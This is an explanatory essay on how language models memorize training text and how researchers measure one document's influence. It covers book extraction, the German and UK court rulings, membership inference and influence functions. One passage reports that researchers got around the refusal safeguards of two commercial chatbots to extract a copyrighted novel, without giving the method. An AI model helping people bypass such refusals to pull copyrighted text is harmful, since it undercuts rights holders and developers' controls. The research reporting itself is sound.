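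These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are so small because each score is the product of 50 token probabilities. A score of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to an average of about 29% per token, and no 50-token stretch of ordinary prose by the same author scored higher. A passage on which the model averages 50% per token scores about 10⁻¹⁵, a trillion times higher.

| Book | Share above its threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
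|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above the threshold. The model had trained on all four books, so training on a book is not enough for a model to reproduce much of it.

Unlike the conformal test, the census has no guaranteed error rate. Its threshold is the highest score from one other book, and overlapping windows are not independent draws. The last column of the table reduces this concern, because most of the memorized text exceeds even a threshold 100,000 times higher.

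This doesn't mean that a user could get these passages out. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition. A text is extractably memorized if it passes the matched comparison and someone can produce it, with near certainty, within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, which they treat as realistic, they find that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. More than half the book is encoded in the weights but practically impossible to extract by this method.

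The two-part definition also answers a common objection to extraction, that a model picking words at random will eventually produce any text. It would, but luck doesn't explain the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that appear within 100,000 attempts. They are many powers of ten more likely under the model than any unseen prose by Dan Brown.

### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The best-known exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the novel's first few words, it would write out nearly the whole book.

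Commercial chatbots are harder to test. Their developers train them to refuse requests to reproduce texts and may filter the output, and outsiders often cannot see the token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested four models in August and September 2025 by having them write at length and measuring how much of a book they reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but they had to get around the safeguards of the other two. They used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. For instance, GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, so its 4% reflects a refusal at least as much as a lack of memorization.

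Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and safeguards change, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how much a current chatbot would reproduce. But the results show that a commercial model's weights can hold a whole novel, and that a model's refusal to recite a novel is not evidence that its weights don't contain it.

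### An ordinary post

A blog post that appears once in a corpus lacks the repetition that helps a model reproduce *Harry Potter*, which fans and reviewers have quoted across the web for decades. *Killer Instinct* is a better comparison, though even a commercially published thriller has had more readers to quote it than most blog posts.

If the 0.74% rate for exact 50-token endings in the Wikipedia results held for the 13 passages in our post, we would expect about one matching passage for every ten posts of this length. That estimate is probably too high, because many websites copy Wikipedia, so the 0.74% is not a rate for text that a model saw exactly once. Matches also tend to come from stock material such as lists and standard phrases, which would be of little interest to an author who hopes that an argument has survived.

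A model could still reproduce an essay, or part of it, word for word if other people reprint it, if one paragraph is widely quoted, or if a developer's classifier scores the page highly enough for the developer to repeat it in the training data. In each case, this would be mainly because of the extra copies. A single widely shared sentence is more likely to be extractable than a careful 1,000-word essay that nobody quoted.

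An author can check this with an open model such as Olmo 3, using their own newer posts as controls. Probably no passage will pass. That would rule out very little, because training could raise a passage's probability ten-billion-fold, from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, and still leave it far below any threshold in the book experiments. Detecting such a trace requires measuring counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without the post.

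### Do the weights contain copies?

Courts have had to decide whether a model's weights legally contain a text it has memorized. If they do, the developer copied the work by training the model, and anyone who downloads the weights copies it again, even if nobody ever asks the model for the text.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich largely ruled in GEMA's favour. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only statistical patterns from all of the training data, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. It also wanted GEMA to show which parts of the model held the lyrics.

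In GEMA's case against OpenAI, simple questions such as what a song's lyrics are had led ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost exactly. The court found the results too long and complex to be coincidence and concluded that the lyrics were in the model's weights. It held that a work can be fixed there as probability values just as well as in any other form. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges held that the exception covers temporary analysis, not lasting reproductions inside a model.

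Long, nearly exact output of lyrics that the model is known to have trained on is about as strong as extraction evidence gets, so the court's factual finding is well supported. Whether the model therefore contains a copy in the legal sense is more open to dispute. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports the company's view that the ruling misunderstands the technology, because models hold no copies that anyone could simply call up.

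In July 2026 the same court went further, ruling against Suno, a company whose model generates music, and ordering it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union that openly sides with rights holders, says the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. Those formats also discard some of the original but keep enough to reconstruct a recognizable version.

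A week before the OpenAI decision, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model trained on its pictures. Getty dropped most of its copyright case during the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to evidence that the training took place on servers outside the UK, where British copyright law doesn't apply. Getty also gave up its claim about the model's output after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts.

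That left the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported into the UK. The judge rejected it on 4 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

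The two courts disagree about the law, but they also had different evidence. The Munich judges had read specific lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. By the end of the London trial, Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the output, and its remaining copyright argument was about the model as a whole. Since memorization varies widely between works, a model could easily contain recognizable versions of nine famous songs and nothing recognizable from millions of stock photographs.

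The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that Szpunar would in principle allow training under the text and data mining exception if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder had not opted out.

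The court adviser wants the Court to decide the part of the case about articles that the chatbot finds by web search, which does not concern the weights. Even there, he would protect only an article's wording, not the facts it reports, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by the end of November 2026. If the Court follows him, its judgment could leave open whether weights contain copies.

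American courts have not yet faced this question either. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect them to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They think this is the most likely outcome under current law but find it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The US Copyright Office takes a broader view and treats anything the weights contain as a fixed copy.

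The choice between these views could decide a case about *The Da Vinci Code*. Under the practical approach, a court would count the 12.3% that someone can extract within 100,000 attempts, or perhaps less, since making that many attempts is hardly straightforward, while under the broader view it might count the whole 68.5%. If nobody can extract an ordinary post, then under the practical approach the weights contain no copy of it. The post's author could still object to the copies the developer made while assembling the training data. In American cases, developers generally admit to making those copies and defend them as fair use, and Lemley and Cooper cite two 2025 rulings that accepted this defence for training language models.

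## What difference one document makes

If two versions of Olmo 3 differed only in whether our 1,000-word post was in the training data, any difference in their behavior would be due to the post. The difference might appear in how well each model predicts the post itself, or in behavior less directly related to it, such as how each model answers a stranger's question about AI assistants.

Repeating a full training run to test one page is far too expensive. Comparing a single run that includes the page with one that doesn't could also mislead, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Researchers instead train many small models and average the results, insert thousands of documents into one run, or estimate the effect with calculus.

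### Four hundred small models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined counterfactual memorization as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that do not

Here x is the document, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. For M, the team used the share of tokens the model's top guess gets right. If models trained with our post guess 48% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it guess 31%, the post scores 0.17.

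The team took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of that collection's documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and about 300 had not. This let the team score every document in a collection with the same 400 models, because training a new pair of models for each of millions of documents would have been impractical. Each model had only 112 million weights.

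The highest scores went to odd-looking text, such as pages in capital letters, tables, lists and pages that mix languages. An announcement entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of particular events scored lower. A story about a suspended student in Texas, for example, scored 0.28. Automated notices about stock options, which barely change from one company to the next, scored about 0.04. The texts that were hardest to predict also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

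Among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because a model that wasn't trained on one copy had often been trained on another. Extraction rates, by contrast, rise with the number of copies.

These models went through their data 60 times, and their predictions on unseen text started to get worse after about five passes. A model trained on a large corpus goes through most posts only once or a few times. Even after 60 passes, 85% of the news articles had never scored above 0.2.

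Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that takes less computation because it needs only the finished model. To separate memorized text from endings that are likely anyway, they compare how likely an ending is after its own opening with how likely it is after many unrelated openings. For example, a model may complete a sentence about an unsolved murder with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. In the largest models of Meta's Llama and OPT families, 55% to 90% of the passages that count as memorized under the usual test were common text of this kind. The new test is a proxy for retraining a model without a given passage. When the team also did that retraining for 50 passages, the two scores had a correlation of 0.71.

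### Why a model would keep single examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that even the best possible learner of general patterns sometimes has to store single examples. He studied classification, in which a program learns to label items correctly. In his informal definition, the program has memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it without that example.

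The argument depends on real data having a few very common kinds of item and a long tail of rare kinds that appear once or twice each. For example, 10% of the photos later uploaded to a bird-naming program might show plumages that appeared exactly once in its training data. The program can't distinguish a rare plumage from a mislabelled photo, because each is a single example unlike anything else. If it ignores all such examples, it will get most of that 10% wrong. Storing them all lets it get most of those new photos right. It also keeps some mislabelled photos, but these do little damage because few new photos resemble them.

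So memorization can be useful even if some memorized examples are not. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, likewise argues that a model probably memorizes all the examples in the tail, but only some of them help it with later cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features, which a model may handle better if it has memorized the individual features.

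On this account, memorizing a post's details helps a model most when they appear nowhere else, for instance when the post is the only public record of how one assistant handled a particular request. It helps less when the post argues that assistants should admit when they have guessed, since many other pages make the same point. But Feldman's theorem is about labels, not running text, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

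### A budget in bits

How much could a model keep if it tried to keep something from every document? Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by compression. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. Suppose a sentence takes 60 bits with a reference model that knows the language in general, and 45 bits with the model under study. The second model then holds 15 bits about that sentence. In symbols,

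unintended memorization of x ≈ log₂ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x)

Morris and colleagues count information as generalization if the reference model already explains it. In their example, a training text states the value of 2 to the power of 100. The value has 31 digits, but a model that can multiply doesn't need to have stored them.

To find the maximum a model can store, the team trained small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. As the researchers added more text, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling each weight's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add storage capacity.

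Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its budget works out as follows:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0019 bits per token

0.0019 bits × 1,300 tokens ≈ 2.5 bits for our post

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 2.5 bits, the model would assign the exact text of the post about six times the probability it otherwise would, which is far too small an increase for it to reproduce a sentence.

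This is an average over the whole corpus, and it doesn't predict what happens to any one post. Storage is very uneven. Llama 3.1 70B holds a complete Harry Potter novel, and the typo "guested" in our earlier example would alone take up 18 bits, seven times the post's average share. The capacity figure also comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so the calculation extrapolates it 400-fold. The team trained larger models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, but only to check a related formula for how easily one can tell whether a text was in the training data.

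The true average may well be lower, because the budget assumes that a model uses all its capacity to store particular texts. When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to real web text, the models memorized specific passages only until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they stored less about individual passages and learned patterns that many texts share.

### Telling whether the post was in the data

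Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers often grade these tests by AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Morris and colleagues predict that simple tests based on a model's loss will do no better than chance once the model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, and the model in the budget above trained on nearly 1,900.

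More elaborate tests do somewhat better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random subsets of a web corpus. To test whether a new model had trained on a document, the researchers compared its score on that document with the scores of 128 of these reference models, some of which had trained on it and some of which had not. With one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. Another model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

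A document can be detected as training data even when it can't realistically be extracted from the model. Of the 1,000 documents the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. But Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of them, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives authors the most direct measurement of the difference one document makes. Ai2 has published the exact order of the data used in the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. The team repeated that 50-billion-token stage with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in 7,814 documents. They chose each one by coin toss from a pair of documents similar in length, source and difficulty. They then compared the new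 model with Ai2's original, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

The documents left out of each pair were needed because the new model also got better at predicting research papers it had never seen, by 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It had trained on thousands of other inserted papers, and some of what it learned carried over. Anyone who compared only the two models would have mistaken many unseen papers for training data. Subtracting the change in the unseen partner from the change in the trained document leaves the effect of training on a document once. That effect averaged 0.0221 nats per token in the main group of 4,832 pairs.

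An effect of this size makes each token about 2.2% more probable on average, so a word at 20% would go to about 20.4%. If it also held for our post, the gains over its 1,300 tokens would add up to 28.7 nats, or 41 bits, making the whole text three trillion times as probable. The text would still be extremely improbable because it is so long. With an average loss of 2.5 nats per token, its probability would rise from about 10⁻¹⁴¹¹ to 10⁻¹³⁹⁹.

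The 41 bits are consistent with the budget of 2.5 because recent text can take up much more than its average share, as long as older text has faded. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents into the last 50 billion tokens, after the model had already trained on 4 trillion. If all the text in those 50 billion tokens left traces of this size, the traces would take up about 1.6 billion bits, and a model with a billion weights has room for about 3.6 billion.

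The average effect was unmistakable, but the test could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document. Its AUC was 0.767. With the cut-off set to give false alarms on 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. A refined version of the score caught 8.8% of the training documents. Short question-and-answer posts from StackExchange were easier to identify, and a cut-off set specifically for them caught 52%.

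Groups of documents are much easier to detect. When the team averaged the scores of 20 documents at a time, the AUC rose to 0.990. An author might therefore be able to show that a model was trained on their blog without being able to show it for any single post. They would need comparable posts that weren't in the model's training data, and a very similar model trained without the blog. Outsiders could train that second model only if the first model's training recipe were fully public.

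The team inserted some research papers several times, and the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Times in the data | Gain in nats per token | Equivalent for a 1,300-token post | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 44 bits | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 74 bits | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 150 bits | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 299 bits | 79% |

The detection rates are rough because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs. But a page that a developer repeats seven times, as Ai2 does with the pages it rates highest on each topic, would probably leave a trace several times as strong as that of a page that appears once.

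### How quickly the trace fades

Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 points during midtraining and found that most of the early traces had disappeared. This loss was not apparent from the end of midtraining alone, when documents that had appeared early seemed to have left about as much behind as documents that had appeared late.

Developers make each training step smaller as midtraining proceeds. An early document therefore changes the weights more, but much more training follows it. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of the peak remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, the effect peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% of it remained. Both effects ended at about 0.018, so measuring only the final model would not reveal the fading.

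Across all the documents, the effect fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 (roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens). The two models trained on the same data after each insertion, so the later updates must have overwritten the effect. The true losses were larger, because the team first measured the effect on average 495 updates after the document, when some of it had already gone.

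After a post appears once at the start of pretraining, the model trains on trillions more tokens, hundreds of times more than in this experiment. Extending the curve that far would be unreliable because step sizes and data differ between the two stages. Hayes and colleagues saw the same tendency in pretraining, where documents from late in the run were easier to detect. A post that a developer selects for midtraining benefits from both a larger share of the data and a place near the end of training.

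A model's memory of a fact also fades with further training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented facts into the pretraining of earlier OLMo models. Each time a model trained on a passage, it became more likely to complete sentences about those facts correctly, but the gain shrank as training continued. If a fact appears in only one post, no other page will reinforce it later.

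The part of a trace that survives midtraining may last. When Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through Ai2's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, even though post-training uses quite different material.

### Effects on other texts

Most authors care less about whether a model can predict their post than about whether the post changes what the model tells other people. The same comparison covers this case if one measures the models' performance on a different text, x′:

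infl(x ⇒ x′) = average of M(A(S), x′) over training sets that contain x − average of M(A(S), x′) over training sets that do not

Counterfactual memorization is the special case where x′ is x itself. Zhang and colleagues used their existing 400 models to calculate the influence of every training document on every document in a separate test set.

For a typical test document, no single training document had an influence noticeably above zero. The large values came from near-copies. The largest, 0.378, came from a news story that was also in the test set because the site had published it at two almost identical addresses. The influence was 0.12 between two sites' versions of a report on a book by Pope Benedict, and 0.036 between two differently worded accounts of a turkey recall. Below 0.02, the researchers could see no connection between the documents.

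Documents with very high memorization scores, above 0.4, tended to have less influence on other texts than documents with middling scores. Many of the high-scoring documents were tables or garbled pages that the models could learn only by rote and that contained nothing useful for other texts. So how well a model has memorized a post is a poor guide to how much the post influences other texts.

Models with 112 million weights may also be too small to pick up connections of meaning. Zhang and colleagues suspected that larger models would show strong influence between documents that share ideas but no wording. Someone writing to make an argument would hope for that kind of influence, but training hundreds of large models to test this would cost too much.

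### Influence functions

Statisticians have long been able to estimate the effect of one data point without repeating the whole analysis. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method to work by Frank Hampel in 1974. It considers what would happen if a document counted very slightly more in training, rather than if it were removed. For a finished model, this can be calculated in four steps using calculus.

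1. Choose an answer the model gave, and calculate the gradient of the loss on it, which has one slope for each weight.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the post in the same way.
3. Adjust the post's gradient for curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the rest of the training data holds a weight firmly in place, and a little extra emphasis on one post barely shifts it.
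4. Multiply the answer's slope by the post's adjusted slope for each weight, add up the products and reverse the sign.

In symbols, with ∇L for a gradient and H for the table of curvatures (the Hessian),

influence = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(post)

A negative result means that emphasizing the post more in training would lower the loss on the answer, making that answer more likely. For example, an imaginary model might have only two weights, where changing one does not affect the slope of the loss along the other.

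| | Slope for the answer | Slope for the post | Curvature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | −0.75 |
| Weight B | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 |

The total is +0.25, so more emphasis on the post would make the answer slightly less likely. Without the curvature adjustment, the total would be −2.5, and the post would appear to support the answer. To estimate the effect of removing the post, we divide the total by the number of training documents and reverse the sign again. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 3.15 billion documents, so removing the post would lower the loss on the answer by about 8 hundred-billionths.

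A model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion curvatures, too many to calculate, so researchers approximate them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that this could work for large models, with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential texts often shared words with the answer in smaller models, but were more often related to it by theme in larger ones. This gives some support to what Zhang's team suspected, though it is based on estimates rather than retraining.

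In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare which training documents most affected a model's answers to factual questions and to mathematical problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For mathematical problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or code, and the same document tended to influence many problems of the same type.

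This may mean that a post about a named chatbot inventing a court case could affect a model's answers to the few questions about that incident. If the post instead shows how to judge whether an answer is a guess, any influence would probably be smaller on each answer but spread over many more. But Ruis and colleagues studied reasoning in mathematics, and nobody has shown that advice on how an assistant should behave works the same way.

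### One post against the noise

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, so a document's effect is a change in the range of models that training might produce. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the whole spread of possible outputs depends on the data. They find that some training examples alter the spread drastically without necessarily changing the average. For example, models trained without a document might all label their guesses as guesses about half the time, while half of those trained with it do so 30% of the time and half 70%, a difference that comparing averages would miss.

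The approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues also supports influence functions. The textbook form of these functions assumes that training has settled at a single best point, which isn't true of large models. The researchers start instead from unrolled differentiation, which follows a document's effect through every later training step, and show that influence functions are a limiting case of it, even without the textbook assumption.

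Banaei and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between the effect of a single post and the noise between training runs. When two runs differed only in the order of their data, a typical document's loss differed by about 0.0075 nats per token. Training on a document once changes the loss on that document by about three times as much. Its effect on other documents can be crudely estimated from the inserted research papers, which came to 60.8 million tokens and together shifted the loss on unseen papers by 0.0421. If each token contributed equally, a text of 1,300 tokens would account for about 0.0000009 of that shift, roughly one part in 8,000 of the difference between two runs. An effect that small could be real, but comparing two models would not reveal it.

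### Disagreement between methods

Influence functions now have many competitors. Some also compare gradients but skip or simplify the curvature adjustment. Others compare the model's internal activity on two texts, use a separate program to compare their meaning, or look for shared words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information agreed moderately about which training texts mattered. Agreement was low between methods that use different kinds, and it varied by task. Even when two methods' full rankings differed, one method's results could often be used to predict which of two texts the other would rank higher.

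Low agreement between methods doesn't show which one is right. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by training a small model for one more step on the texts each method ranked highest for a sentence, then measuring how much the sentence's probability changed. On a model trained on Wikipedia summaries, the top text from BM25, a decades-old word-matching method, changed the probability by 159%. The top text from the team's own method changed it by 134%, and the top text from TrackStar, a modern gradient method, changed it by 4%, compared with 2% for a random text. In a test on imitating the style of old novels, the team's method did far better than BM25 when each method's 20 highest-ranked texts were used.

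The poor result for TrackStar isn't conclusive, since Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the part that adapts its curvature estimate to each question. The test may also favour shared wording, because an extra training step on a text raises the probability of the phrases it contains. To check their results, the team removed the top-ranked texts and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the texts their own method ranked highest did the most damage, but they had the resources to do this for only a handful of generated passages.

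In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace part of the confusion to the questions researchers ask. Removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing part of the corpus are different changes, and an estimate of one change's effect may be wrong for the others. A document that helped a model learn something early may add nothing if the model trains on it again later. Researchers also can't find the effect of a group of documents by adding up their individual scores.

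Zachary Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to find the documents behind a small model's toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common words or from isolated offensive words in harmless documents. When the researchers scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the worst clusters, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

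An author whose post tops a list of influential documents should therefore ask how the tool made the list. A match in OlmoTrace, for instance, shows that the model could have learned a phrase from the post, but the model might have given the same answer without training on it.

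## When a model knows the author

A model that can't reproduce any of a writer's posts may still describe the writer's views correctly, because it can pick up information about a person from many pages. Privacy researchers call this entity-level memorization. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number. If the model later writes a different sentence about calling John Smith and includes the right number, it has kept the link between the man and the number but not the wording. It could link a blogger's name to an opinion in the same way.

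### How many pages state a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

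People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not simply harder. The team also deleted all the relevant documents for 100 questions at each level of frequency and retrained a smaller model without them. It did much worse on the common facts, which suggests that the documents had caused the earlier correct answers. Its accuracy on the rare facts could not fall much, because the original model had mostly got them wrong too.

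Frequency still matters in models newer than BLOOM. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions written from its training data. When the subject of a question appeared exactly once in the corpus, the 7-billion-weight model chose the right answer 54% of the time and the 32-billion-weight model 68%. For frequent subjects, the figures were 87% and 92%.

Guessing alone would give a score of 25%. A model that guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer would score 54% if it knew about 38% of the answers, and 68% if it knew about 58%. Those estimates are probably too high, because a model can often rule out an implausible option without knowing anything about the subject. The team also counted exact names, so a subject that seemed to appear once may have appeared elsewhere under another name. Still, a single mention can be enough for a model to recognize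 the right answer. A chatbot asked what a blogger thinks has to produce an answer without being given options, and Ye and colleagues argue that rare facts are much harder for a model to produce than to recognize.

Publishing more about an obscure person later may not help much. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training finished models on new documents. The models picked up facts about frequently mentioned subjects but often lost them. For rarely mentioned subjects, the gains were small and brief, and the models never learned some of these subjects at all. *LMEnt* (2025) reports patterns of learning and forgetting that it doesn't explain, and suggests that, besides frequency, the timing of a fact in training and the form of the name matter.

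### Saying it in different words

Repeating a page in the training data helps a model recite it, but the model may still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people, each with a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models on the biographies hundreds of times, until the models could predict them almost perfectly. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

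The models answered 9.7% of these questions correctly with one biography per person and 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order.

The difference comes from what the models had linked the employer to. After training on a single biography per person, a model's internal activity showed almost no sign of the employer until just before the employer's name, after the birth date, university and other details. The model had learned that this particular series of sentences leads to Meta, rather than that Anya Forger works at Meta, so a question that gives only her name doesn't supply the text it had linked to the answer. After training on varied biographies, a model's activity already showed the employer right after the person's name.

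Real models have some advantages over these. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about some people into the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about other people, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else. Developers now use machines to rewrite many web pages before training, which could give even a single post several wordings.

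The experiment tested simple facts, so extending it to opinions takes some guesswork. But a blogger who has argued for fifteen years that assistants should admit when they have guessed has probably made the point in dozens of ways. Other people's pages may matter even more, because critics and admirers write the blogger's name next to the opinion. A post usually gives its author's name once, in the byline, and then uses "I", and the pipeline for Dolma deleted some bylines.

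### A blogger, a forum user and a person with one post

Suppose the blogger has 3,000 indexed pages of 1,000 words each, or about 3.9 million tokens. A pseudonymous forum user has written 200 comments of 50 words each, or about 13,000 tokens. Our 1,000-word post, at 1,300 tokens, is all its author has written.

A large model will probably remember the blogger's main opinions and associate them with the blogger's name, but it probably won't remember details that appear in only one of the 3,000 posts. If asked about those details, it may guess what such a writer would be likely to think. So even a good summary of the blogger's views is weak evidence that the model remembers any particular post.

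The forum user's comments might leave a measurable trace as a group, since Banaei and colleagues could detect sets of 20 documents almost perfectly. But a model still might not be able to describe the person who wrote them, because few people discuss an ordinary commenter by username, and 200 comments on unrelated subjects may not repeat any opinion.

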